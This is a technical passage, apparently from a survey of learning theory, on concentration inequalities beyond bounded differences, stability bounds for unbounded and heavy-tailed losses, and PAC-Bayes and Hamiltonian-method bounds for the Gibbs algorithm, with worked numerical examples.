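The stability bounds of the previous section require a $\gamma$ that holds for every sample and a loss that never exceeds $M$. Ordinary learning problems can violate either requirement. Suppose a learner has 10,000 observations and picks whichever of two classifiers makes fewer training errors, where one has a true error of 10% and the other 20%. If the two are nearly tied on a sample, replacing one observation can reverse the choice, so for the zero-one loss $\gamma$ is 1 and the bounds are useless. By Hoeffding's inequality, however, a near-tie has probability below $10^{-21}$. In regression with normal noise, a single new label can change the squared error by any amount, so the constants $c_k$ are infinite and McDiarmid's inequality gives no bound, although very large changes are rare there too.

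### Changes that are small with high probability

In *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (2002), Kutin and Niyogi used an extension of McDiarmid's inequality that Samuel Kutin had proved. It concerns functions that are weakly difference-bounded by $(b,c,\eta)$. Replacing an observation with a fresh draw changes such a function by at most $c$, except with probability $\eta$ over the sample and the draw, and never by more than $b$. If $c=\lambda/n$ and $\eta=e^{-Kn}$ for constants $\lambda$ and $K$ (here $\lambda$ is not the regularisation strength), then for large $n$ and a limited range of $t$

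$$P\big(|f-E[f]|\ge t\big)\le4\exp\left(-\frac{nt^2}{40\lambda^2}\right).$$

The exponent is 80 times smaller than McDiarmid's with $c_k=\lambda/n$. For $\lambda=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the two-sided margin is 0.155 instead of 0.016.

Uniform stability can be weakened by allowing the loss to change by more than $\gamma$ at some test point with probability at most $\eta$. The learner with two classifiers satisfies this condition with $\gamma=0$, but a learner can fail it even when its classifiers just output "yes" above a threshold on $[0,1]$. If changing any observation shifts the learned threshold slightly, the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at some test point between the old and new thresholds.

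Kutin and Niyogi therefore defined training stability, which constrains the loss only at points in the sample. With probability at least $1-\eta$, replacing an observation with a new one changes the loss at the new point by at most $\gamma$, and the average loss on the $n-1$ shared observations by at most $\gamma$. Stability of the true risk alone would not guarantee a small generalisation gap. A learner that memorises the training labels and predicts "yes" everywhere else has an almost constant true risk, but its training error is zero, so its gap is the share of "no" labels in the population.

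If training stability holds with $\gamma=\lambda/n$ and $\eta=e^{-Kn}$, the gap exceeds $t$ in absolute value with probability at most

$$4\exp\left(-\frac{nt^2}{1440(\lambda+M)^2}\right),$$

again for large $n$ and a limited range of $t$. Even with $\lambda=0$ and $M=1$, a margin of 0.1 at $\delta=0.01$ takes about 860,000 observations.

The requirement that $\eta$ be exponentially small is strict. Kutin and Niyogi state that, when the labels come from a predictor in the class, empirical risk minimisation meets it for every distribution if and only if the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is finite. The threshold class, which has dimension 1, is a counterexample. With uniform inputs and a true threshold of 1/2, their example learner misses the threshold by about $1/(2n)$ on average, so the loss at a new point changes with probability of order $1/n$, which is not exponentially small. Kutin's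 general inequality also covers larger values of $\eta$.

### Extending the function from the good samples

Combes (2015), in *An extension of McDiarmid's inequality*, removed the worst-case constant $b$. Let $\mathcal Y$ be a set of samples that the data miss with probability $\eta$. The condition is that for any two samples $x$ and $y$ in $\mathcal Y$, including pairs that differ in many observations,

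$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le\sum_{k:\,x_k\ne y_k}c_k.$$

Outside $\mathcal Y$ the function can be anything. Let $m$ be the mean of $f$ given that the sample lies in $\mathcal Y$. Then for $t\ge\eta\sum_kc_k$

$$P(f-m\ge t)\le\eta+\exp\left(-\frac{2\big(t-\eta\sum_kc_k\big)^2}{\sum_kc_k^2}\right).$$

One cannot simply apply McDiarmid's inequality given $\mathcal Y$, because conditioning on $\mathcal Y$ generally makes the observations dependent. Combes instead extends $f$ from $\mathcal Y$ to all samples by setting

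$$\bar f(x)=\inf_{y\in\mathcal Y}\Big(f(y)+\sum_{k:\,x_k\ne y_k}c_k\Big).$$

This function equals $f$ on $\mathcal Y$ and satisfies the bounded-difference condition everywhere, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to it. Its mean is at most $m+\eta\sum_kc_k$, which explains the shift in the bound.

The result concerns the conditional mean because the ordinary mean can be far from every typical value. For example, let $f$ equal $2^n$ if $n$ fair coins all show tails and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1, but it is almost always 0, which is also its conditional mean.

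For the learner with two classifiers, let $\mathcal Y$ contain the samples in which the better one makes fewer errors. On $\mathcal Y$ the gap is that of a single fixed classifier, so $c_k=1/n$. With $\eta<10^{-21}$, the margin is 0.0152, the same as for a classifier chosen in advance. With $\eta=0.001$ and the same constants, the margin at $\delta=0.01$ rises to 0.0163, and the bound gives no guarantee for $\delta$ below 0.001.

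Lutz Warnke's method of typical bounded differences, published in 2016, uses two constants for each observation, a typical change $c_k$ on a set of good samples and a worst-case change $b_k$ elsewhere. The tail has McDiarmid's form, up to a constant in the exponent, with $c_k+\theta b_k$ in place of $c_k$. A small $\theta$ reduces the contribution of $b_k$, but the bound then multiplies the probability of a sample outside the good set by a factor of order $n/\theta$. Some worst-case control is unavoidable because the bound is for deviations from the ordinary mean. Li and Liu note that the method has been useful in combinatorics, where typical and worst-case changes are often easy to tell apart.

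In a random network, the largest possible change in the number of triangles can be far greater than the usual change. If each of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 people are friends independently with probability 0.1, the mean number of triangles is about 166,000. Adding or removing one friendship changes the count by the number of friends the two people share, which can be 998 but is usually about 10. With $c_k=998$, McDiarmid's margin at $\delta=0.01$ is over a million.

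Let $\mathcal Y$ contain the networks in which no two people share more than 40 friends. The random network falls outside $\mathcal Y$ with probability below $10^{-7}$. Any network in $\mathcal Y$ can be changed into any other by first removing friendships and then adding them, without leaving $\mathcal Y$, so Combes's condition holds with $c_k=40$. The margin falls to about 43,000, compared with a true margin of about 5,000.

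### Light tails in each observation

A different repair suits functions for which large changes are always possible but have a light tail. In 2014, Aryeh Kontorovich assumed a distance $d$ between observations and a function that changes by at most $d(x,x')$ when $x'$ replaces $x$. The sub-Gaussian diameter $\Delta_k$ is the smallest sub-Gaussian parameter of $\varepsilon\,d(X_k,X_k')$, where $X_k'$ is an independent copy of $X_k$ and $\varepsilon$ is a fair random sign. Kontorovich's inequality is

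$$P\big(f-E[f]\ge t\big)\le\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\sum_k\Delta_k^2}\right).$$

A standard normal observation has an infinite range, but under the ordinary distance its $\Delta^2$ is 2. For the average of 10,000 such observations, the bound gives a margin of 0.043 at $\delta=0.01$, while the true margin is 0.023. If an observation has a finite range $c$, then $\Delta$ is at most $c$, and the bound's margin is at most twice McDiarmid's.

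Maurer and Pontil (2021), in *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-type Concentration Inequalities*, dispensed with the distance and measured the tails of the function itself. Their basic object is the centred conditional version $f_k$: fix all observations except the $k$-th, and subtract from $f$ its mean over $X_k$. This leaves a random variable that depends only on $X_k$, with one version for each choice of the other observations. For a sum, $f_k$ is simply $X_k-E[X_k]$. Two norms measure its tail,

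$$\|Z\|_{\psi_2}=\sup_{p\ge1}\frac{\|Z\|_p}{\sqrt p},\qquad\|Z\|_{\psi_1}=\sup_{p\ge1}\frac{\|Z\|_p}{p}.$$

A finite $\psi_2$ norm means that $Z$ is sub-Gaussian. A finite $\psi_1$ norm means that it is sub-exponential, which also allows exponential variables and squares of normal ones. The two theorems are

$$P(f-E[f]>t)\le\exp\left(\frac{-t^2}{32e\,\sup_x\sum_k\|f_k\|_{\psi_2}^2}\right),$$

$$P(f-E[f]>t)\le\exp\left(\frac{-t^2}{4e^2\sup_x\sum_k\|f_k\|_{\psi_1}^2+2e\,t\,\max_k\sup_x\|f_k\|_{\psi_1}}\right).$$

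Like Bernstein's inequality, the second bound has a normal tail for small $t$ and an exponential one for large $t$. The supremum over samples is outside the sum, so the observations need not all have their worst effect on the same sample.

The proofs use the entropy method and need a bound on the entropy of a single observation. For a centred variable $Y$, this entropy is at most $\ln E[e^{2Y}]$. An exponential-moment bound for the terms of a sum therefore gives a bound for general functions, but with larger constants.

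For the average of 10,000 exponential variables with mean 1, the sub-exponential theorem gives a margin of 0.087 at $\delta=0.01$. A third theorem replaces the $\psi_1$ norm in the leading term with a lower moment, and gives a margin of 0.054 with the fourth moment. The true margin is about 0.023.

These norms are also smaller when large values are rare. If a centred variable lies between $-1$ and $1$ and exceeds $\epsilon$ in absolute value with probability at most $\epsilon$, its $\psi_1$ norm is at most $2/(e\ln(1/\epsilon))$, which is 0.053 for $\epsilon=10^{-6}$. This bound depends only logarithmically on $\epsilon$, so the gain is much smaller than with an exceptional set.

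Maurer and Pontil applied the theorem to principal subspace analysis, which looks for the $d$-dimensional subspace that best reconstructs the data, measured by the squared distance between each point and its projection. If the length $\|X\|$ of the data vectors is sub-Gaussian, its square is sub-exponential. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true reconstruction error of every subspace exceeds its empirical error by at most

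$$16e\,(\sqrt d+1)\,\big\|\|X\|\big\|_{\psi_2}^2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}n},$$

provided that $n\ge\ln(1/\delta)\ge\ln2$. The dimension of the data does not appear explicitly, but it can enter through the norm.

The Rademacher argument of 2002 also extends to unbounded data, because only its last step, which bounds the fluctuation of the supremum, requires bounded losses. One example is linear regression with absolute error, parameters of length at most 1, inputs of length 1 and standard normal labels. With 10,000 observations and $\delta=0.01$, the bound on the difference between empirical and true error, over all predictors at once, is 1.8. This is more than twice the mean absolute label, so the bound is not useful at this sample size. It falls below 0.1 at about 3.3 million observations.

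### Why heavy tails leave a polynomial term

If the observations have only a few finite moments, no exponential bound can hold for all deviations. Let each of 10,000 symmetric observations exceed $x$ in absolute value with probability $x^{-3}$, for $x\ge1$. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.017. With a normal tail, it would reach 1 with probability around $10^{-724}$. But a single observation above 10,000 adds more than 1 to the average, and the probability that at least one occurs is about $5\times10^{-9}$. Large deviations are most likely to come from one extreme observation, and the probability of such an observation decays only as a power of the deviation.

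Li and Liu proved bounds that include this effect by comparing $f$ with a sum of independent variables. By induction on the number of observations, they showed that for every $p\ge1$

$$\|f-E[f]\|_p\le2\,\Big\|\sum_k\sup_xf_k\Big\|_p,$$

where the supremum is over the values of the other observations. Any moment inequality for sums then carries over to $f$. If every $f_k$ has variance at most $\sigma_k^2$ and a $p$-th absolute moment of at most $b_k$, for some $p\ge2$ and for all values of the other observations, their tail bound is

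$$P\big(|f-E[f]|\ge t\big)\le\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{C\sum_k\sigma_k^2}\right)+\frac{C_p\sum_kb_k}{t^p}.$$

For sums, this is Sergey Nagaev's 1979 inequality up to constants. Li and Liu call the supremum inside the norm a major weakness of their method, because it reintroduces a form of boundedness. The supremum disappears if a function $H_k(X_k,X_k')$ that depends only on the old and new values bounds the change in $f$.

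Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Stability beyond bounded differences*, start from this condition. If $H_k$ has a finite $p$-th moment for some $p\ge2$, then

$$P\big(|f-E[f]|>t\big)\le\frac{3(1+2/p)^p\sum_kE[H_k^p]}{t^p}+2\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{(p+2)^2e^p\sum_kE[H_k^2]}\right).$$

The constant in the exponent is small. Suppose 10,000 symmetric observations each exceed $x\ge1$ in absolute value with probability $x^{-5}$. With $p=4$ and $\delta=0.01$, the new bound gives a margin of 1.3 for their average, while Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.13. The new bound is smaller only when $\delta$ is below about one in 21,000.

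When $p$ lies between 1 and 2, the variance may be infinite. Lei and colleagues then have, for every $Q\ge1$,

$$P\big(|f-E[f]|>t\big)\le\sum_kP\Big(H_k>\frac t{4Q}\Big)+2\left(\frac{e\,4^pQ^{p-1}\sum_kE[H_k^p]}{t^p}\right)^Q.$$

The first term is the probability of a single large jump. A large $Q$ makes the second term decay faster, so the jump determines the tail. Lei and colleagues illustrate this with one observation for which $H$ follows Student's $t$ distribution with two degrees of freedom. The tail of $H$ is of order $t^{-2}$, which the bound reproduces, while Markov's inequality for the $p$-th moment gives only $t^{-p}$ with $p<2$. *Fuk-Nagaev inequality in smooth Banach spaces* (2025) uses the classical martingale decomposition for a similar purpose and covers vector-valued functions.

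### An exponential tail on one side

An extreme observation can move some functions in one direction only. An example is the gap $R(h)-\hat R(h)$ for a fixed predictor with a non-negative loss. One enormous loss in the sample makes the training error too high and the gap strongly negative, but the gap can never exceed $R(h)$ because the training error is at least zero. The possibility of an extreme observation therefore does not affect the upper tail of the gap, which is the one that matters for a guarantee.

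Eshima and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem for general functions. Let $D_k$ be the largest increase in $f$ that one can achieve by changing observation $k$ alone. The condition is that for some $p$ with $1<p\le2$

$$V=\sup_x\sum_kE_k\big[D_k^p\big]<\infty,$$

where $E_k$ averages over observation $k$ with the others fixed. This implies that $f$ is bounded above, but its lower tail can be heavy and its variance infinite. The theorem is

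$$P\big(f-E[f]\ge t\big)\le\exp\left(-\frac{p-1}p\cdot\frac{t^{p/(p-1)}}{V^{1/(p-1)}}\right).$$

For $p=2$ this is $\exp(-t^2/(2V))$, the tail bound for a normal variable with variance $V$. For $p=1.5$ the exponent grows like $t^3$.

As described earlier, the proof bounds the logarithm of the exponential moment through the reverse divergence $D(\mu\|\mu_s)$. Eshima and colleagues reduce it to one-coordinate divergences by what they call reverse tensorisation. Let $\rho$ be the density of the tilted law relative to $\mu$. Then

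$$E[(\rho-1)\,sf]=D(\mu_s\|\mu)+D(\mu\|\mu_s).$$

The proof reveals the observations one at a time, averaging over all possible orders, and writes $\rho-1$ as the sum of the $n$ resulting changes in the conditional mean of $\rho$. The decoupling inequality from Maurer's proof, applied to one observation at a time, bounds the contribution of each change by a divergence in the classical direction plus a one-coordinate reverse divergence. The classical divergences add up to at most $D(\mu_s\|\mu)$, which cancels the same term on the right-hand side. The remaining term is a weighted average of the sum of the one-coordinate reverse divergences, so it is at most the supremum of that sum over all samples.

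The one-coordinate estimate comes from the inequality $e^{-u}\le1-u+u^p/p$ for $u\ge0$. Setting $u=sD_k$ bounds the reverse divergence of observation $k$ by $s^pE_k[D_k^p]/p$. The sum over the observations is at most $Vs^p/p$, and the Chernoff method completes the proof. Classical tensorisation with the Herbst identity gives $Vs^p/(p(p-1))$, which makes the margin 1.6 times as wide at $p=1.5$ and equally wide at $p=2$.

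For a fixed predictor with a non-negative loss, $D_k$ is at most $\ell(h,Z_k)/n$. If $M_p$ is the mean of $\ell(h,Z)^p$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R(h)-\hat R(h)\le M_p^{1/p}\left(\frac p{p-1}\cdot\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n\right)^{(p-1)/p}.$$

Gholamali Aminian had proved this bound for averages earlier in 2026. For example, suppose the loss exceeds each $x\ge1$ with probability $x^{-1.8}$. Its mean is 2.25, its variance is infinite, and $M_{1.5}=6$. With 10,000 observations, the true risk exceeds the training error by at most 0.37, except with probability 0.01, and by at most 0.53, except with probability one in a million. In the other direction, there is a probability of about 0.0006 that the sample contains a loss above 10,000, which alone raises the training error by more than 1.

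The same margin applies to the largest gap $\Phi$ over a whole class if $M_p$ is the largest $p$-th moment of any predictor in the class. The predictor $h_k$ with the largest gap when observation $k$ is left out does not depend on $Z_k$, as in the calculation behind Bousquet's inequality. Leaving out that observation raises $\Phi$ by at most $\ell(h_k,Z_k)/n$, so the moment bound applies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor's gap is therefore at most $2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n$ plus this margin. The moment condition alone does not make the Rademacher complexity small or even finite.

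The theorem is also useful for bounded losses. In the earlier example of linear predictors, if no predictor in the class has a mean squared loss above 0.01, the theorem gives a margin of 0.0030 around the mean of $\Phi$, while Bousquet's inequality gives 0.0069. However, Bousquet's inequality uses the variance of the loss, which can be much smaller than its mean square.

Eshima and colleagues also treat the median-of-means estimator, which divides the sample into blocks and takes the median of the block averages. They know of no earlier exponential bound on how far this estimator rises above its own mean when the data are heavy-tailed.

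### Stability bounds for unbounded losses

A learned predictor complicates matters, because an extreme training observation can also move the predictor. Lei and colleagues limit both effects by functions of the observations. Replacing $Z_i$ by $Z_i'$ in training changes the loss at any test point by at most $\gamma H(Z_i,Z_i')$, and exchanging the test point $z$ for $z'$ changes the loss by at most $\gamma'G(z,z')$. The gap then changes by at most $2\gamma H+\gamma'G/n$. If $H$ and $G$ have finite $p$-th moments for some $p>2$, the gap is, up to constants that depend on $p$, at most

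$$\gamma\|H\|_1+\Big(\gamma\|H\|_2\sqrt n+\frac{\gamma'\|G\|_2}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\ln\frac1\delta}+\Big(\gamma\|H\|_pn^{1/p}+\frac{\gamma'\|G\|_p}{n^{1-1/p}}\Big)\delta^{-1/p}.$$

One example is a learner that predicts the sample mean of the labels and whose loss is the absolute error. Replacing one label moves the prediction by $|Y_i-Y_i'|/n$, so $\gamma=1/n$ and $\gamma'=1$ when $H$ and $G$ are the distance between labels. The gap changes by at most $3|Y_i-Y_i'|/n$. For standard normal labels, Kontorovich's inequality gives a margin of 0.13 at $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, roughly nine times the true margin. For exponential labels with mean 1, Maurer and Pontil's sub-exponential theorem gives 0.35. Li and Liu extend the same argument to tails heavier than exponential but lighter than any power law, and leave the resulting generalisation bounds to the reader.

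All these bounds combine the effects of the observations in the same way as the 2002 bound and contain $\gamma\sqrt n$. As Lei and colleagues point out, $\gamma$ must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$ for their bound to vanish, whereas for bounded losses and uniform stability it need only shrink faster than $1/\ln n$. Since August 2026, it has been enough in the latter case for $\gamma$ to tend to zero, however slowly.

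Eshima and colleagues suggest stability bounds for heavy-tailed losses as a promising application of their theorem but do not derive one. Combining their theorem with that of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen gives a bound without the factor $\sqrt n$ for algorithms that are uniformly stable in the ordinary sense. An algorithm can be uniformly stable even when the loss is unbounded. For example, regularised regression with the absolute error and inputs of length at most 1 has $\gamma\le2/(\lambda n)$ however extreme the labels are, because the slope of the loss is at most 1 everywhere.

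Recall that the gap differs by at most $2\gamma$ from the average of the terms $g_i$, and that the proof of August 2026 splits each $g_i$ into $k_i$, which depends on $Z_i$ alone, and a remainder $h_i$. The bound $M$ on the loss is necessary only for the $k_i$. The remainders contribute at most $32p\gamma$ to the $L_p$ norm of the gap, whatever the size of the loss. Each $k_i$ is a constant minus the loss at $Z_i$ averaged over training samples. That averaged loss is non-negative, so the one-sided theorem bounds the average of the $k_i$. For $\delta\le0.27$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

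$$R-\hat R\le2\gamma+32e\,\gamma\ln\frac2\delta+M_p^{1/p}\left(\frac p{p-1}\cdot\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}n\right)^{(p-1)/p},$$

where $M_p$ is the mean $p$-th power of the learned predictor's loss on new data. With $M_{1.5}=6$ as before, $\lambda=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is 0.48, of which heavy-tailed sampling error accounts for 0.39. For a million observations and $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$ it is 0.55, and now the stability term accounts for 0.46.

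This combination requires a bound on how much each training observation can change the predictor. It does not cover the learner that predicts the sample mean, because one extreme label can move its prediction arbitrarily far. The available bounds for that learner use the distribution of the changes and include a factor of $\sqrt n$.

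## The Gibbs algorithm and noisy stable algorithms, 2018 to 2024

Near a tie, a single observation can reverse the choice between the two classifiers of the previous section. A learner that chooses at random avoids this jump if the probability of each choice changes smoothly with the training errors. The Gibbs algorithm works this way. It starts from a prior $\pi$, a distribution over predictors fixed before the data arrive, and draws a predictor $h$ from the distribution $G_\beta$ with density

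$$\frac{dG_\beta}{d\pi}(h)=\frac{e^{-\beta\hat R(h)}}Z,\qquad Z=\int e^{-\beta\hat R(h)}\,d\pi(h).$$

$\beta$ is the inverse temperature and the normalising constant $Z$ is the partition function. Both names come from statistical physics, where energy takes the place of the training error. At $\beta=0$ the learner samples from the prior regardless of the data. As $\beta$ grows, its samples concentrate on the predictors with the smallest training error.

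Suppose the two classifiers have equal prior weight and make 10% and 20% training errors. The odds of choosing the first over the second are $e^{0.1\beta}$, which is 2.7 to 1 at $\beta=10$ and 22,000 to 1 at $\beta=100$. Replacing one observation moves each training error by at most $1/n$, so it changes the odds by a factor of at most $e^{2\beta/n}$. With 10,000 observations and $\beta=100$ this factor is 1.02, even if the two training errors are equal.

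The Gibbs distribution also solves an optimisation problem. Among all distributions $\rho$ over predictors, it minimises

$$E_{h\sim\rho}\big[\hat R(h)\big]+\frac1\beta D(\rho\|\pi).$$

This is the penalised problem that Bousquet and Elisseeff analysed in 2002, with $\lambda=1/\beta$. For $K$ predictors with equal prior weight, the mean training error of $G_\beta$ exceeds the smallest training error by at most $\ln K/\beta$, which follows from comparing $G_\beta$ with the distribution that always picks the best predictor. For a thousand predictors this bound is 0.069 at $\beta=100$ and 0.0069 at $\beta=1{,}000$. A larger $\beta$ therefore fits the sample better, and the question is how much it increases the generalisation gap.

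### One draw or many

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") are the usual tool for learners that output a distribution $Q_S$ over predictors after seeing a sample $S$. The classical ones bound the mean gap over $Q_S$, which is the gap of a learner that draws a new predictor for every prediction. In *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) argue that such a learner is unsuitable for medical diagnosis, because the same patient could receive a different answer each time. Practitioners usually draw one predictor and keep it. Drawing only once also saves computation, because the Monte Carlo methods that sample from Gibbs distributions often converge slowly.

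A small mean gap does not guarantee a small gap for a single draw. Suppose $Q_S$ gives probability 0.02 to a predictor that has memorised the sample and has a gap of 0.5, and the rest to predictors with no gap. The mean gap is only 0.01, but any bound that holds for a single draw with 99% confidence must be at least 0.5. Gaps can also be negative, so large gaps of opposite sign can average to nearly zero.

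A single-draw bound holds with probability $1-\delta$ over the joint draw of the sample and the predictor. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) traces these bounds to 2007 work by Gilles Blanchard and François Fleuret and by Olivier Catoni. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), the main disadvantage of these bounds is that the penalty depends on the drawn predictor as well as the sample, which makes them harder to minimise.

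### The PAC-Bayes theorem with a data-dependent prior

Classical PAC-Bayes theorems require a prior that does not depend on the sample. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, showed that the basic inequality does not need this restriction. Let $\pi_S$ be a prior that may depend on the sample, let $F(h,S)$ be any function, and let

$$\xi=E_S\,E_{h\sim\pi_S}\big[e^{F(h,S)}\big].$$

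Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample and one draw $h$ from $Q_S$,

$$F(h,S)\le\ln\frac{dQ_S}{d\pi_S}(h)+\ln\frac\xi\delta,$$

and with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample,

$$E_{h\sim Q_S}\big[F(h,S)\big]\le D(Q_S\|\pi_S)+\ln\frac\xi\delta.$$

The proof starts with the product of $e^F$ and the density of $\pi_S$ relative to $Q_S$. The mean of this product under $Q_S$ is the mean of $e^F$ under $\pi_S$, so its mean over both the sample and the draw is $\xi$. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds $\xi/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, and taking logarithms gives the first statement. For the second, we average over $h$ before applying Markov's inequality, and also use Jensen's inequality.

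Write $\Delta(h,S)=R(h)-\hat R(h)$ for the gap, let losses lie between 0 and 1, and take $F=s\Delta$. If the prior is fixed, the two means in $\xi$ can change places. For each fixed $h$, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the mean of $e^{s\Delta}$ over samples by $e^{s^2/(8n)}$, so $\xi$ obeys the same bound. The log density of the Gibbs distribution relative to its prior is at most $\beta$, because $Z$ is at least $e^{-\beta}$. With the best $s$, a single draw from the Gibbs distribution therefore satisfies

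$$\Delta(h,S)\le\sqrt{\frac{\beta+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $n=10{,}000$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\beta=100$ the bound is 0.072. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, prove a bound of the same order, $\sqrt{\beta/n}$, for a form of noisy gradient descent whose stationary distribution is a Gibbs distribution. It holds at every moment of training, if training starts from the prior.

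The order $\sqrt{\beta/n}$ comes from the density ratio, which is large because the learned distribution is far from the prior. If the prior is the Gibbs distribution, the ratio equals 1 and its logarithm is 0. But $\xi$ is then harder to bound. The prior now depends on the sample, so the two expectations can no longer be swapped and Hoeffding's lemma does not apply directly.

### Bounds from privacy and from stability

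One way to handle a data-dependent prior is to limit how much it can depend on any single observation. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, require an $\varepsilon$-differentially private algorithm to choose the prior. An event that involves both the sample and the output of such an algorithm then has a probability of at most $\delta'$ plus $e^k$ times the probability it would have if sample and output were independent, where

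$$k=\frac{\varepsilon^2n}2+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(2/\delta')}2}.$$

One can therefore use a bound for fixed priors with a smaller failure probability. For $\varepsilon=0.02$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta'=0.005$, $k$ is 5.5, so it is enough to make the failure probability 240 times smaller than independence would require.

The resulting bound is stated for the divergence between two coin tosses,

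$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Let $\hat R(Q)$ and $R(Q)$ be the mean training error and the mean true risk of a predictor drawn from $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$ at once,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\|R(Q)\big)\le\frac{D(Q\|\pi_S)+\ln(4\sqrt n/\delta)}n+\frac{\varepsilon^2}2+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar proved in 2007 that one draw from the Gibbs distribution is $2\beta/n$-private. Rivasplata and colleagues give the corresponding bound with the Gibbs distribution as prior. If the learner also uses this distribution, the divergence term is zero and the right-hand side is 0.0016 at $\beta=100$. By Pinsker's inequality, the mean gap is then at most 0.028.

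Dziugaite and Roy wanted priors for neural networks, but nobody can sample exactly from a Gibbs distribution for these networks, and the privacy guarantees for practical samplers were too weak for the theorem. They therefore proved that a Gaussian prior remains usable if its centre is close to one that a private algorithm would have chosen.

They also quote an earlier bound by Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor from 2013. Its prior is a Gibbs distribution with the true risk in place of the training error. Nobody can compute this prior, but it is valid because it does not depend on the sample, and its divergence from the actual Gibbs distribution has a bound depending only on $\beta$, $n$ and $\delta$. In the form they quote, the bound on the mean gap at $\beta=100$ is 0.035.

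In 2020 Rivasplata and colleagues also bounded $\xi$ directly, with $F=\sqrt n\,\Delta$. They compared it with the exponential moment for a predictor drawn independently of the sample. The difference is at most the mean of $\sqrt n\,\Delta$ under the Gibbs distribution reweighted by $e^{\sqrt n\Delta}$. The reweighted distribution again changes little when one observation changes, so the exchange argument for the mean gap of a stable algorithm applies to it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a single draw satisfies

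$$\Delta(h,S)\le\frac{4\beta}n+\frac{2+\ln\big((1+\sqrt e)/\delta\big)}{\sqrt n}.$$

In the standard setting this bound is 0.116, worse than the 0.072 from a fixed prior. Its first term is proportional to $\beta/n$ instead of $\sqrt{\beta/n}$, but the constants are large. At $\delta=0.01$ it improves on the fixed prior only with more than about 58,000 observations, and then only for intermediate values of $\beta$. The logarithm of $1/\delta$ appears without a square root because the proof fixes $s=\sqrt n$ instead of adapting it to $\delta$.

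### Maurer's method

Maurer (2024), in *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms*, found a shorter argument that covers many randomised learners at once. Suppose that $Q_S$ has a density of the form

$$\frac{dQ_S}{d\pi}(h)=\frac{e^{H(h,S)}}{Z(S)},\qquad Z(S)=\int e^{H(h,S)}\,d\pi(h).$$

The function $H$ is called the Hamiltonian, and for the Gibbs algorithm it is $-\beta\hat R(h)$. The measure $\pi$ need not have total mass 1, so it can be ordinary volume in parameter space.

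The goal is to bound the mean of $e^{s\Delta}$ over the sample and the draw, since Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Delta(h,S)\le\frac1s\Big(\ln E_S\,E_{h\sim Q_S}\big[e^{s\Delta}\big]+\ln\frac1\delta\Big).$$

Let $\Lambda(h,S)=H(h,S)-\ln Z(S)$ be the log density, and let $\bar\Lambda(h)$ be its mean over samples for a fixed predictor $h$. Writing the draw as an integral over $\pi$ and changing the order of integration gives

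$$E_S\,E_{h\sim Q_S}\big[e^{s\Delta}\big]=\int e^{\bar\Lambda(h)}\,E_S\Big[e^{s\Delta(h,S)+\Lambda(h,S)-\bar\Lambda(h)}\Big]d\pi(h).$$

Now replace the inner mean by its largest value over $h$ and take it out of the integral. What remains is the integral of $e^{\bar\Lambda(h)}$. By Jensen's inequality, $e^{\bar\Lambda(h)}$ is at most the mean of $e^{\Lambda(h,S)}$ over samples. For every sample, $e^{\Lambda(h,S)}$ is a probability density and integrates to 1, so the remaining integral is at most 1. Therefore

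$$E_S\,E_{h\sim Q_S}\big[e^{s\Delta}\big]\le\sup_h\,E_S\Big[e^{s\Delta(h,S)+\Lambda(h,S)-\bar\Lambda(h)}\Big].$$

On the right-hand side, $h$ is fixed rather than randomly drawn. The gap of a fixed predictor has mean zero, so the exponent is a function of independent observations minus its mean, and exponential-moment bounds from the concentration literature apply to it.

For the simplest result, assume that replacing one observation changes $H(h,S)$ by at most $c$, for every $h$. The replacement then multiplies $e^{H(h,S)}$ by a factor between $e^{-c}$ and $e^c$ for every $h$, so the integral $Z(S)$ changes by a factor in the same range. Hence $\ln Z$ also moves by at most $c$, and the log density $\Lambda$ by at most $2c$. The gap of a fixed predictor moves by at most $1/n$. The exponent thus satisfies the bounded-difference condition with constant $s/n+2c$, and the moment bound behind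 McDiarmid's inequality gives

$$\ln E_S\,E_{h\sim Q_S}\big[e^{s\Delta}\big]\le\frac n8\Big(\frac sn+2c\Big)^2=\frac{s^2}{8n}+\frac{sc}2+\frac{nc^2}2.$$

Inserting this in the bound on $\Delta$ and choosing the best $s$ yields, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample and the draw,

$$\Delta(h,S)\le\frac c2+\sqrt{\frac{c^2}4+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\le c+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

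For the Gibbs algorithm $c=\beta/n$, so

$$R(h)-\hat R(h)\le\frac\beta n+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

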